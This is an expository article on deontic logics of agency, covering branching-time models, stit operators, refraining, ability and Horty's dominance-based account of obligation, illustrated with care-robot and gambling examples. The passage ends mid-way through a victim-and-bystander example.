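# Deontic logics of agency: judging an agent's choices by the histories it could have brought about

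## Moments, histories and choices: what a trace leaves out

Deontic logics of agency are formal systems for working out what an agent ought to do, given the choices open to it and to other agents. They combine two older subjects. Deontic logic is the study of what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition, and the logic of action is the study of what makes an outcome an agent's doing. Philosophers developed both with people in mind, and computer scientists now apply the combination to machines such as driverless cars.

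The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) uses a borrowed car to explain the purpose of a deontic logic. If you are obligated to return a friend's car by noon, it follows that not returning it by noon is impermissible and that returning it is obligatory. A deontic logic should license inferences like these and block bad ones, such as the inference from "it is obligatory that p" to "p". The corresponding inference for necessity is valid, since whatever is necessarily true is true. But people break their obligations, so "ought" needs different rules from "necessarily".

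Engineers run into the same problem when they write traffic rules as statements of necessity. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, consider the rule that an autonomous car should stay in its lane. If the rule is written as "necessarily, the car stays in its lane", it is contradicted once the car leaves its lane, and anything follows from a contradiction. The formula is then useless for deciding what the car should do next. They also distinguish four statements that are easy to confuse: the car will change lanes (perhaps because it hits a slippery patch), the car sees to it that it changes lanes, the car can change lanes, and the car ought to change lanes. None of these is automatically equivalent to any other, and only the first concerns the course of events alone.

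### What a formula can express about a trace

A trace is the record of a single course of events: a sequence of positions, with a list of the basic statements that are true at each one. A robot's log is a trace. The most widely used language for describing traces is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. Besides "not", "and" and the other ordinary connectives, it has operators that move along the sequence:

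- X φ is true at a position if φ is true at the next position.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at a position if ψ is true there or at some later position, and φ is true at every position before that one.
- F φ is true if φ is true now or at some later position, and G φ is true if φ is true now and at every later position. Both are definable from U.

"The alarm is always answered" becomes G(alarm → F answered), which means that if the alarm sounds at any position, somebody answers it at that position or a later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) has a similar specification for computers that exchange messages. Whenever one computer sends a message, an acknowledgement eventually comes back, and the message is not marked as sent before then.

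An engineer who adopts such a formula as a requirement keeps the obligation outside the logic. The formula gives the content of the rule, and a trace on which it is false is a breach but creates no contradiction. This works well and is enough for a great many rules, but it makes the verdict depend only on the trace.

### From a line to a tree

A model can represent what could have happened instead by letting the line of events fork. This idea is older than its use in computing. Arthur Prior, who founded modern temporal logic, wanted a formal account of time that left room for human freedom, and in 1958 Saul Kripke suggested to him that the future be drawn as a tree. Prior developed the suggestion in a 1967 book, and Richmond Thomason cleaned up the formal details in 1970. *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action* (Müller 2014) describes how Belnap and several collaborators added agents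 to the tree from the 1980s onward. The standard reference is *Facing the Future* (2001), by Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. The structure is usually called "branching time", a name Belnap disliked because only the possible courses of events branch, not time itself.

The tree consists of moments, ordered by a relation "earlier than". If two different moments both come before a third, then one of the two is earlier than the other. Each moment therefore has exactly one past but may have several futures. A history is a complete path through the tree. More exactly, it is a set of moments in which, of any two, one is earlier than the other, and to which no further moment can be added without breaking this condition. For a moment m, H_m is the set of all histories that pass through m. In these terms, a trace describes one history but doesn't show where other histories branched off from it.

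Once the tree forks, a moment alone no longer determines whether a statement about the future is true. If one history through a moment leads to a patient's death and another to recovery, "the patient will die" is true at that moment with respect to the first history and false with respect to the second. So formulas have truth values at a pair, written m/h, of a moment and a history through it. Prior also considered (and preferred) a system without the second component, in which "it will be" means "on every history, it will be". As Müller points out, people don't use the future tense this way. Someone who predicts rain and then sees it rain thinks the prediction was true, even after learning that sunshine had been possible.

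Evaluating statements at a pair m/h, a moment and a history, raises a puzzle about predictions, because nothing at the time of speaking determines which history is the right one. The puzzle matters less when we judge conduct after the event, because the record then gives us the history, at least as far as it goes.

A statement is settled at m if it is true at m on every history in H_m. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives the example of its being Tuesday, which no choice available to anyone now could change.

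These logics represent agency by dividing the histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) motivates this division by noting that an agent usually cannot make one particular future the actual one, but can act so that some previously possible futures are ruled out. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, if I go to a concert, my friends may or may not join me, but every future in which I stayed at home is no longer possible.

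For each agent α and moment m, the model partitions H_m, the set of histories through m, into non-empty sets so that each history belongs to exactly one of them. These sets are α's choices at m, and making a choice rules out every history outside it. An agent with nothing to decide at m has a single choice, H_m itself.

Under this definition, a choice is just the set of histories that it leaves open, with no name or inner description such as "press the button". Xu's *Combinations of Stit and Actions* adds named actions to the theory because earlier versions lacked them. The basic models also contain no beliefs or intentions, as Müller stresses. Attributing a choice to a robot at m is therefore a claim about how the histories through m divide, and the robot may or may not have contained any representation of the alternatives.

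### The two standing conditions

Almost all of this literature imposes two conditions on choices.

Under the condition of **no choice between undivided histories**, an agent cannot choose at m between two histories that run together past m to some later moment. Formally, if m is earlier than m′, then each agent has a single choice at m that contains all the histories through m′. For example, a railway line might have two sets of points, one after the other, and two platforms beyond the second set. A signaller at the first set can send the train towards the platforms or away from them, but the second set determines which platform it reaches.

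Shea-Blymyer and Abbas draw a tree to illustrate the condition. Six histories, h₁ to h₆, pass through a moment m, and four, h₁ to h₄, continue together to a later moment m′. At m the agent has two choices, {h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄} and {h₅, h₆}. At m′ it has three, one of which is {h₂} alone. The agent could not choose h₂ alone at m, but it could already plan to take that option on reaching m′.

**Independence of agents** means that any combination of different agents' choices at a moment is possible. Formally, for any selection of one choice per agent at m, at least one history lies in all of the selected sets. Xu illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors, where whatever sign one player throws, the other can throw any of the three. In a grid with one player's signs as rows and the other's as columns, each of the nine cells contains at least one history. Game theory makes the same assumption about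 strategic games, but there a cell usually holds exactly one outcome. In the logic of agency, a cell may hold many histories, since chance can also divide them.

Independence is the more disputable of the two, and Bentzen (2009) calls it "rather strong" in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*. Sergot (2021) collects its defenders' reasons in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*. Xu argues that an option is a real alternative for an agent only if taking it is up to that agent alone. Belnap and Perloff argue that one agent's options can depend on another's only if the other chose earlier, so simultaneous choices cannot interfere. Independence has to be an extra assumption in a tree of moments. Müller notes that the tree does not represent places, so a modeller cannot derive two agents' independence from the distance between them.

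Sergot also gives a small example in which the condition fails. Either of two agents can move, but they cannot both move at once, so there are three possible transitions: a moves, b moves, or neither does. Each agent has the option of moving, but the two options have no history in common. Two care robots at a doorway that admits one at a time are in this position. The modeller can sometimes repair such a case by splitting the moment in two, so that one agent chooses first and the other's options depend on the result. Sergot does not consider this a general solution, since people often model actions in quick succession as simultaneous, and Sergot thinks the condition is unwanted in those models.

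Neither condition requires a tree. In *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2019) state both for models made of possible worlds linked by relations, where a moment is a cluster of worlds and a choice is a smaller cluster inside it.

### One death in two trees

Suppose that at moment m, at night in a hospital ward, a patient's alarm sounds while a care robot stands in the corridor. The robot can go to the bedside or continue on its round. All that is recorded is that the alarm sounds, nobody answers it, and the patient dies. This record could belong to either of the two trees below, which both contain the same history h₀.

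| Tree | History | Robot's choice at m | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h₀ | continue | alarm unanswered, patient dies |
| A | h₁ | go | alarm answered, patient recovers fully |
| A | h₂ | go | alarm answered, patient survives with lasting damage |
| B | h₀ | continue | alarm unanswered, patient dies |
| B | h₃ | go | alarm answered, patient dies |

In tree A the robot has the choice {h₁, h₂}, and the patient lives on both of its histories. Those two part only after the robot has reached the bedside, so the robot cannot choose between them at m, but it does not need to. In tree B the patient had a rupture that nobody on the ward could have treated in time. Death was settled at m. "The robot could have prevented the death" means that at m the robot had a choice on all of whose histories the patient lives. The statement is true in A and false in B. (Had the patient died on h₂, it would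 be false in A as well, though going would still have given the patient a chance.)

No LTL formula, evaluated on h₀, can separate the two trees. The proof is an induction on the length of formulas:

1. The basic statements have the same truth values at each position of h₀ in both trees, because it is the same history.
2. If two formulas agree across the trees at every position, so do their negations and their conjunction.
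3. To evaluate X φ or φ U ψ at a position of h₀, one looks only at other positions of h₀, where φ and ψ already agree.

So every LTL formula has the same truth value on h₀ in A and in B. No LTL formula can therefore express "the robot could have prevented it", which is true in one tree and false in the other. For instance, G(alarm → F answered) is correctly false on h₀ in both trees, since the robot left the alarm unanswered in both. This shows that the robot breached the requirement, but not whether the breach made the patient worse off.

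A richer language for traces would not distinguish the two cases. If we add operators for the past, such as the "since" that Hans Kamp introduced alongside "until" in 1968, or exact deadlines in minutes, the induction still works, with one more line for each new operator. The argument depends little on logic, because any procedure whose only input is the trace, whether a formula, a program or a human reviewer with no knowledge of the ward, has the same input in both cases.

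### Quantifying over histories, and labelling the trace

Computer science has had branching-time logics for decades. The best known are CTL and its extension CTL\*, which add quantifiers over paths: ∃ for "on some history from here" and ∀ for "on every history from here". These logics can distinguish tree A from tree B, because the formula ∃G ¬dead, "on some history the patient never dies within the period on record", is true at m in A and false at m in B.

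A third tree, C, has the same moments, histories and basic statements as A, but in C the robot is locked in its charging dock and only the night nurse could have gone to the bedside. The nurse now has the choice between {h₀} and {h₁, h₂}, and the robot has the single choice {h₀, h₁, h₂}. The patient could have lived in both trees, but that was up to the robot only in A. Every CTL\* formula still has the same truth value in C as in A, because CTL\* has no way to refer to the division of histories into choices.

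An engineer could reasonably add the basic statement "the robot goes" to the model. CTL\* can then express that the robot goes on some history, and that the patient lives on every history on which it goes, which does separate A from C. But nothing in CTL\* makes "the robot goes" behave like a choice. It could be true because a porter pushed the robot into the room. The modeller has to decide that going was the robot's choice, and has to impose the two standing conditions by hand if they are to hold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use CTL\* to describe how events unfold over time, and a separate division into choices to fix who controls what. The "sees to it that" (stit) operators are based on that division. A rival family of logics instead attaches the agents' moves to the steps of the model, in what its users call concurrent game structures.

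The other response keeps the trace and adds a label, "alternative available", at each position where the robot could have prevented the death. The label appears at m in tree A but not in tree B, so the two traces now differ, and an ordinary LTL formula can distinguish them.

This is formally acceptable. Logicians have long argued over whether basic statements may contain what Prior called "traces of futurity", meaning that their truth depends on what comes later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on temporal logic gives the usual test for excluding them, which is that a basic statement must have the same truth value on every history through a moment. "Alternative available" passes this test because it is true at m in tree A on every history through m, even though what makes it true lies after m, on h₁ and h₂.

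The label cannot replace the tree, because whoever writes it at m must already know which histories pass through m, how the robot's options divide them, and whether the patient lives on every history in at least one option. The labeller has therefore answered the counterfactual question before the trace logic is used. LTL also cannot catch a labelling mistake. If "alternative available" and "death settled" appear at the same position, the trace is still consistent in LTL, which treats the two labels as unrelated basic statements. They contradict each other in the tree, and anyone who has the tree can check which is wrong. A reviewer who wants to ask about the nurse, or about lasting damage instead of death, also needs a new label each time.

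Labels are still useful in practice, because a designer with a good model of the ward can compute them in advance and a simple monitor can then read them off the log as the robot works. The monitor is exactly as reliable as the model used to compute the labels.

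## What "seeing to it that" means, and what refraining means

The stit operators (short for "sees to it that") let a formula refer to an agent's choices. A stit operator applies to a whole sentence, such as "the patient lives". Belnap's *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (1991) traces this way of analysing action to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 explained doing as bringing it about that something is, or is not, the case. Brian Chellas gave such an operator an explicit semantics in a 1969 study of imperatives. Any sentence can follow the operator, including one about what somebody sees to, and the definition of refraining depends on this.

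### Two operators on one tree

The choice α makes at m/h is the one that contains h, and the two operators in common use are both defined from it:

- [α cstit: A] is true at m/h if A is true at m on every history in the choice α makes at m/h.
- [α dstit: A] is true at m/h if [α cstit: A] is true there and A is false at m on at least one history through m.

The "c" stands for Chellas, although Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, point out that Chellas's own operator did not include the independence of agents. The "d" stands for "deliberative", a version that Franz von Kutschera published in 1986 and John Horty found independently. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, then used it to study omission, ability and obligation.

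Suppose the care robot in the hospital ward has a third option at m. As in tree A, it can continue on its round or go to the bedside, but it can also page the night nurse, who may or may not arrive in time. "The patient lives" means the patient is alive the next morning.

| At m | h₀ (continue) | h₁ (go) | h₂ (go) | h₃ (page) | h₄ (page) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | death | full recovery | lasting damage | lasting damage | death |
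| the patient lives | false | true | true | true | false |
| [robot cstit: the patient lives] | false | true | true | false | false |
| [robot dstit: the patient lives] | false | true | true | false | false |
| [robot dstit: the patient recovers fully] | false | false | false | false | false |
| [robot cstit: the alarm sounds] | true | true | true | true | true |
| [robot dstit: the alarm sounds] | false | false | false | false | false |

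On h₃ the patient lives and the robot's page helped, but the robot did not see to it that the patient lives, because the same choice also contains h₄, where the patient dies. This standard is demanding, and Belnap and Perloff (1993) concede in *In the realm of agents* that people seldom guarantee the outcomes they take credit for, so they call stit only an approximation to the English phrase. The standard also doesn't require the agent to move. On h₀ the robot's choice guarantees that the patient dies, and the death was not already settled, so [robot dstit: the patient dies] is true there.

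The two operators differ only over what is settled. It is true on every history that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on every history in any choice an agent makes. Every agent, even one who is asleep, therefore "sees to it" in the cstit sense that 2 + 2 = 4. The dstit operator rules this out because it requires a history through m on which A is false, and there is none on which 2 + 2 is not 4. The alarm is a more ordinary example, since it sounds at m whatever the robot does next. In *Session 9*, a set of course notes from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, a student can study or slack on a day when rain is settled, so in the cstit sense the student sees to it that it rains.

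The extra requirement means that, under dstit, an agent can see to it that something is true without seeing to everything that follows from it. On h₁ the robot sees to it that the alarm sounds and the patient lives, taken as one statement, because that conjunction is false on h₀. But the robot does not see to it that the alarm sounds, although this follows from the conjunction. Belnap thinks agency should work this way: someone who bandages a casualty sees to it that a casualty is bandaged, but not that there is a casualty.

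### The achievement operator

The operator that Belnap and Perloff introduced in 1988 looks backwards. A dstit statement is true or false at the moment of choice, and its A usually concerns the future. The achievement operator, sometimes written astit, is true or false once the result is in. [α astit: A] is true at a moment m₁ if there is an earlier moment w, called the witness, such that:

- A is settled at every moment simultaneous with m₁ that α's choice at w left open, and
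- A is not settled at some other moment that is simultaneous with m₁ and was still possible at w.

The next morning on h₁, the robot has seen to it in this sense that the patient is alive, and m is the witness. Unlike dstit, the definition needs a way of saying that moments on different histories are simultaneous.

In Belnap's example of a ten-minute mile, a runner keeps up the right pace but could drop out at any point before the finish. There is no last such point, so no single earlier choice guaranteed the time. To credit the runner with the time, Belnap has to let a whole chain of choices serve as the witness. With dstit each choice is judged at its own moment, so this problem does not arise, but a deed spread over many choices needs a further account.

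### Ability, and doing the same thing twice

◇A means that A is true on some history through moment m. An agent α is able to see to it that A if ◇[α cstit: A] is true, meaning that at least one of α's choices guarantees A. Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, calls this causal ability because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants or knows.

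Possibility is weaker than the ability to see to something. In the ward, "the patient recovers fully" is possible at m because it is true on h₁. But the robot cannot see to it, because the only choice containing h₁ also contains h₂, where it is false.

Ability also obeys different rules from possibility and necessity. If A and B are each necessary, then so is their conjunction. But the robot is able to see to it that the patient lives (by going) and able to see to it that the patient dies (by continuing), and it cannot see to both. If "A or B" is possible, then at least one of A and B is possible. But the robot is able to see to it that the patient either recovers fully or survives with lasting damage, without being able to see to either outcome in particular.

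An agent can have this kind of ability without knowing how to use it. Suppose a robot stands before a door with two buttons, and the door may be wired in either of two ways. At moment m₁ the left button opens it, and at moment m₂ the right button does. The robot cannot tell which moment it is at. Pressing the left button is the set {k₁} at m₁ and {k₃} at m₂, and pressing the right button is {k₂} at m₁ and {k₄} at m₂. The door opens on k₁ and k₄. At both moments the robot can see to it that the door opens, and it may even know that it can, but it does not know which button to press.

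Each of these sets is an action token, which exists at only one moment. "Press the left button" is an action type, which corresponds to a different set of histories at each moment where the robot can do it. The basic theory has only tokens, so it cannot express that the robot would be doing the same thing by pressing the left button at m₁ as at m₂. Horty and Eric Pacuit add action types and, as Khaitovich reports, an operator, [α kstit: A], which means "α executes an action type that α knows to guarantee A". [robot kstit: the door is open] is false whichever button the robot presses, because neither action type opens the door at both moments.

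Jan Broersen has proposed replacing action types with an ordinary knowledge operator. On this account, α has the ability if it is possible that α knows that α sees to it that A. Sergot considers action types essential in any case, but wonders whether a theory that includes them should still be called stit, since stit was originally attractive because it did not require naming actions.

### Refraining

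An agent can fail to see to it that A without refraining from seeing to it that A. The student did not see to it that it rained, and could not have. In the ward example, the robot fails on every history to see to it that the patient recovers fully, and nobody would say that it refrained from doing so.

Under the standard definition, α refrains from seeing to it that A if α sees to it that α does not see to it that A, written [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: A]]. Georg Henrik von Wright gave a different account in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* describes it as inaction coupled with ability, meaning that α does not see to it that A but could have.

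In the ward both accounts give the same answers. The robot refrains from seeing to it that the patient lives on h₀, h₃ and h₄, where it chose something other than going. On h₃ the patient lives anyway. Refraining from seeing to A is therefore compatible with A, and it differs from seeing to it that A is false, which the robot does only on h₀. (This makes refraining a natural candidate for an account of allowing.)

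The two accounts agree because they are equivalent for dstit. The proof also yields Horty and Belnap's result that refraining from refraining amounts to doing. Let D stand for [α dstit: A].

1. D has the same truth value on all histories within one of α's choices. Whether the choice guarantees A depends on the choice as a whole, and whether A is settled depends only on m.
2. So if D is false at m/h, α's choice there guarantees that D is false. Then α sees to it that D is false, provided that this was not already settled, which means provided that D is true on some other history through m. Refraining is therefore "D is false, and ◇D". This is von Wright's account.
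3. Let R stand for this refraining. R also has the same truth value throughout each choice, so the same reasoning shows that refraining from refraining is "R is false, and ◇R".
4. Suppose that α refrains from refraining. Since ◇R is true, ◇D is true as well, because R includes ◇D. R itself is false, so "D is false, and ◇D" is false. Since ◇D is true, D must be true too, and α sees to it that A.
5. Suppose instead that D is true. Then R is false. By the definition of dstit there is a history through m on which A is false, and D is false there too. On that history α refrains, so ◇R is true. Hence α refrains from refraining.

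Step 5 also shows that an agent who sees to it that A could have refrained from doing so. More generally, an agent can see to it that A (in the dstit sense) if and only if the agent can refrain from doing so. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's notes call this an Aristotelian principle.

The achievement operator lacks this last property. In one of Belnap's examples, an agent makes a choice that guarantees Q. The only alternative would have left it to chance whether the agent later faced another choice about Q. On some histories in that alternative, the agent never gets to refrain, so no choice available at the first moment would have guaranteed refraining.

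For the achievement operator, even the equivalence between doing and refraining from refraining needs an extra assumption, that nobody makes infinitely many choices in a finite time. *Doing and refraining from refraining* (1994) discusses this condition. Belnap calls agents who violate it "busy choosers" and uses one to construct a counterexample that he admits he does not understand in intuitive terms. The proof for dstit does not need the assumption because every step is evaluated at the same moment m.

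Refraining matters for obligations because Belnap and Perloff think that every obligation is an obligation to see to something. D'Artagnan's father tells him never to sell the old yellow horse, and on their view this is an order to refrain from selling it. They conjecture more generally that being forbidden to see to Q is the same as being obligated to refrain from seeing to Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, because an obligation not to bring something about and an obligation to refrain from it could differ when the agent was never able to bring it about.

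### The rules the operators obey

A modal operator is normal if it meets two conditions. First, if it applies to "if A then B" and to A, it also applies to B. Second, it applies to every logically valid formula. "It is settled that", written □, is normal, and so is cstit for each agent. Both obey the strong set of rules known as S5, because each requires a formula to hold at every history in a cell of a partition. The dstit operator meets the first condition but not the second, since no agent dstit-sees to anything valid. Ability fails the first condition. The robot is able to see to it that the patient dies, and by saving the patient it can also see to it that if the patient dies then 2 + 2 = 5, but it cannot see to it that 2 + 2 = 5.

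Xu gave a complete set of axioms for cstit without temporal operators. Apart from the S5 rules, it needs only the principle that whatever is settled is guaranteed by every choice, and a principle for the independence of agents:

◇[1 cstit: A₁] ∧ … ∧ ◇[n cstit: Aₙ] → ◇([1 cstit: A₁] ∧ … ∧ [n cstit: Aₙ])

If each of several agents is able to see to something, then it is possible that they all do so at once.

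Independence implies that no agent can see to it, in the dstit sense, that another agent sees to something. Suppose that α and β are different agents and that [α cstit: [β cstit: A]] is true at m/h. Take any history h′ through m. By independence, α's choice at h and β's choice at h′ share a history g. Since g is in α's choice at h, [β cstit: A] is true at g. Since h′ is in the same choice of β's as g, A is true at h′. Because h′ was arbitrary, A is settled at m. So [α dstit: [β dstit: A]] is never true, because it would require A to be settled, and β cannot dstit-see to something settled.

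Chellas found it bizarre to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something. Belnap and Perloff reply that ordinary sentences of this form mean something else. Their examples come from *The Three Musketeers*. When Queen Anne sees to it that d'Artagnan retrieves her diamond tags, her order obligates him to retrieve them but does not guarantee that he will. Cardinal Richelieu sees to it that a man either agrees to spy on his own wife or returns to his cell, and the man chooses which. In other cases an agent makes somebody else's action highly probable. An agent can also prevent another from doing something later, for instance by kidnapping them. These readings cover a great deal of ordinary speech, but anyone using the logic has to decide which one is meant, because the English grammar does not settle it.

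### Groups, and how hard the reasoning is

The definitions extend to groups. A group's choice at m/h is the set of histories that belong to every member's choice. In an example from the Bochum notes, a student can study or slack and a professor can prepare or do research. The seminar is great only if the student studies and the professor prepares, so they can guarantee a great seminar together but not alone. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) describes the group's choices as made up of the members' choices "and no more".

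If a group sees to something, so does every larger group that contains it, even if the extra members did nothing useful. Belnap and Perloff therefore define a strict version, which requires that no smaller group within it would have sufficed.

To study how well a computer can do this reasoning, logicians usually ask how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true at some moment and history in some model. Balbiani and colleagues determined the complexity of this problem for formulas about individual agents without temporal operators. With one agent it is NP-complete, like satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic. With two or more agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Both results hold for cstit and dstit. The problem is decidable for any number of agents because every satisfiable formula has a model whose size is at most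 exponential in the formula's length.

Earlier proofs of decidability worked by bounding the size of models in this way. Lyon and van Berkel wrote the first proof-search procedure that always terminates for these logics, with or without obligations. It takes any formula and returns either a proof or a model in which the formula is false. A user can inspect the proof or model, which is useful if the formula represents a claim about what a machine was obligated to do.

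Satisfiability is even harder to determine for groups. Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber showed in 2008 that the satisfiability problem for group stit is undecidable once there are at least three agents. The reason is easiest to see if the three agents' joint choices always leave exactly one history. The histories then form a three-dimensional grid, with one dimension for each agent's choice. A pair of agents fixes two coordinates and leaves the third free, so each of the three operators for pairs ranges over histories along one dimension. This is the structure of a logic called S5³, which Roger Maddux had proved undecidable. The operators for individual agents are too coarse to reproduce S5³, because an individual fixes only one coordinate and leaves two free. The difficulty arises in reasoning about all possible trees, not in evaluating a formula on a single small tree, as in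 the table for the ward.

### Agents who can block each other

Sergot objects to independence because agents can block each other, as the two care robots, a and b, do at the narrow doorway. On history g₀ neither goes through, on g₁ only a does, and on g₂ only b does. Robot a's choices are {g₁} and {g₀, g₂}, and b's are {g₂} and {g₀, g₁}. On g₁, b sees to it that b stays where it is, because b's choice guarantees this and it was not already settled. Since a's choice {g₁} contains only that history, a sees to it that b sees to it that b stays, which could not happen if the agents were independent.

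Belnap and Perloff discuss a similar case in which there are too few coins for Porthos to repay a debt and Athos to buy meals as well. They deny that both men are able to do these things. If Porthos can guarantee that the coins repay the debt, whatever anyone else does, then Athos has no choice at that moment that guarantees that the coins buy meals. They believe that a true counterexample would have to be as strange as the correlations between distant particles in quantum mechanics.

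In the doorway example, this means that "go through" was never an option for either robot, and the modeller should have written "try to go through". Suppose chance decides which robot succeeds if both try. All four combinations of options are then possible, so independence holds, but the verdicts change. If a tries and b does not, b alone sees to it that b stays. If both try and a gets through, neither robot individually sees to it that b stays, since b might have been the one to succeed. A log recording only that a went through and b stayed is consistent with both cases.

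A designer who knows what the robots attempted can use this repair, but it does not address Sergot's point about actions in quick succession.

Giving up independence also causes problems, as Sergot's examples show. A person on a high building may jump, which would certainly be fatal. An onlooker may scream, but only if the person jumps. If we put both decisions at one moment, there are three histories: jump and scream, jump without a scream, and no jump. The onlooker's choice to scream contains only the first history, in which the person dies. Since the death was not already settled, the onlooker who screams sees to it that the person dies. The same model could describe a sniper who may shoot the person, but only if the person jumps, because nothing in it records which event depends on which. In the onlooker's case, the modeller can repair the verdict by putting the jump at an earlier moment,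 so that the death is already settled when the onlooker screams.

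## What an agent ought to do: from best histories to best choices

The stit operators describe what an agent sees to and could see to, but they do not rank the options. To derive obligations, a modeller usually gives every history h a number, Value(h), which is higher for histories that are better as a whole. Bentzen notes that the numbers can stand for moral or legal value. Only their order matters, so a history with value 10 is better than one with value 5, but not twice as good.

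### The ought-to-be thesis

"It ought to be that A", written ◯A, is true at m/h if A is true on all the best histories through m. (If every history has a better one, ◯A instead requires that A be true on some history and on every history at least as good as that one.) This definition does not mention agents, so it can be true that it ought to rain even though nobody can make it rain.

Roderick Chisholm proposed in 1964 that "S ought to bring it about that p" means "it ought to be that S brings it about that p". Horty (2001) stated this thesis precisely in *Agency and deontic logic* to show that it is mistaken. Under this thesis, α ought to see to it that A when ◯[α cstit: A] is true. It is attractive because "Ann ought to apologise" and "it ought to be that Ann apologises" sound like the same claim.

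The thesis does handle some difficult cases. EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), slides from a summer school on agent systems, includes Horty's example of Karen, who has $10,000 and wants a horse priced at $15,000. She can offer the $10,000, which the owner may accept or reject, or she can throw the money away. On the best history the owner accepts, so it ought to be that Karen becomes $10,000 poorer. She can see to it that she becomes poorer by throwing the money away, but the thesis does not imply that she ought to see to it. On the best history she makes the offer, which doesn't guarantee that she becomes poorer, since the owner might have refused.

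### Two gambles

In Horty's counterexample, an agent has $5 and can either keep it or bet it on a coin toss. In the first version, the agent ends with $10 after a win and nothing after a loss. In the second, a win only returns the $5. The value of each history is the money the agent has at the end.

| | Gamble and win | Gamble and lose | Keep the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10 | 0 | 5 |
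| Second gamble | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the first gamble, the only best history is the one on which the agent gambles and wins. The agent's choice on that history guarantees that it gambles, so ◯[α cstit: α gambles] is true and, according to the thesis, the agent ought to gamble. Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review of Horty's book, adds that the odds make no difference, so the agent would have the same duty if the chance of winning were one in a million.

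The second gamble produces the opposite mistake. Gambling cannot leave the agent with more than $5 and may leave it with nothing, so the agent surely ought not to gamble. But there are now two best histories, and the agent gambles in one of them. "The agent sees to it that it does not gamble" is false in that history, so the thesis does not imply that the agent ought to keep the money.

Both mistakes arise because the thesis picks out the best individual histories, but an agent can only choose a set of histories. The history with the win is in the same set as the history with the loss.

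### Comparing choices instead of histories

Horty's replacement compares whole choices. For two sets of histories X and Y, X ≤ Y means that every history in Y is at least as good as every history in X. In the first gamble, neither choice is ≤ the other, because keeping the stake (5) is better than losing (0) but worse than winning (10). In the second, gambling ≤ keeping the stake, but not the reverse.

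With several agents this comparison is too cautious. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019) has an example of a student who can study or slack while an administrator decides whether the examiner will be strict or lenient. Suppose the values are as follows:

| | Strict examiner | Lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 5 | 10 |
| Slack | 0 | 6 |

The sets are not ordered by ≤, since slacking under the lenient examiner (6) is better than studying under the strict one (5). But the student does better by studying whoever the examiner is. The definition of dominance uses this kind of reasoning by cases:

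- A **state** for α at m is a combined choice of all the other agents at m. If there are no other agents, the only state is H_m, the set of all histories through m.
- K′ **weakly dominates** K if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S.
- K′ **strongly dominates** K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′. (Game theorists call this weak dominance, as Bentzen points out.)
- A choice is **optimal** if no other choice strongly dominates it.

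If α has finitely many choices, at least one is optimal. If none were, each choice would be strongly dominated by another. Since strong dominance has no cycles, moving from each choice to one that dominates it would never repeat a choice, so α would need infinitely many.

When α has finitely many choices, the obligation formula ⊙[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if A is true at m on every history in every optimal choice of α at m.

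With infinitely many choices there may be no optimal one. Suppose an agent names a whole number, and higher numbers have higher values. Every choice has a better one, so the simple definition would make everything obligatory, because every statement is true throughout all of zero optimal choices. Horty's general definition avoids this. It makes ⊙[α cstit: A] true if, for every choice K that does not guarantee A, there is a choice K′ such that:

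1. K′ strongly dominates K,
2. K′ guarantees A, and
3. every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees A.

For any limit, such as 100, the agent then ought to name a number above it, but there is no particular number that it ought to name.

In the first gamble neither choice dominates the other. Both are optimal, so the agent has no duty to gamble and no duty not to. In the second gamble, keeping the stake strongly dominates gambling and is the only optimal choice, so the agent ought to keep it.

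| | Ought-to-be thesis | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | ought to gamble | no duty either way |
| Second gamble | no duty either way | ought to keep the stake |

Each account yields a duty that the other lacks, so the two are logically independent. But they never contradict each other when there are finitely many histories. Suppose all the best histories lie in choices that guarantee A, but all optimal choices guarantee ¬A. Then a choice K that contains a best history h is not optimal, so some optimal K′ strongly dominates it. In the state that contains h, every history in K′ must be at least as good as h, and is therefore also one of the best. But K′ guarantees ¬A, which contradicts the first assumption.

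The definition depends on the independence of agents, which ensures that every choice shares at least one history with every state. The two care robots at the narrow doorway violate this condition. Suppose the history where neither robot goes through has value 0, the one where only a goes has value 1, and the one where only b goes has value 100. No history has both robots going, so in the state where b goes, the comparison of a's choices involves an empty set and holds trivially in both directions. Only the state where b stays affects the result, and there it is better for a to go. The same reasoning applies to b, so the definition implies that each robot ought to go, although they cannot both do so.

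### A victim and a rescuer

Bentzen gives an example in which an attacker is holding up a victim. The two agents are the victim, who can resist or not, and a bystander, who can help or not. They cannot communicate with each other.

| | Victim resists | Victim does not resist |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander helps | 4 (nobody is hurt) | 3 (both are wounded) |
| Bystander does not help | 1 (the victim is tortured to death) | 2 (the victim dies quickly) |

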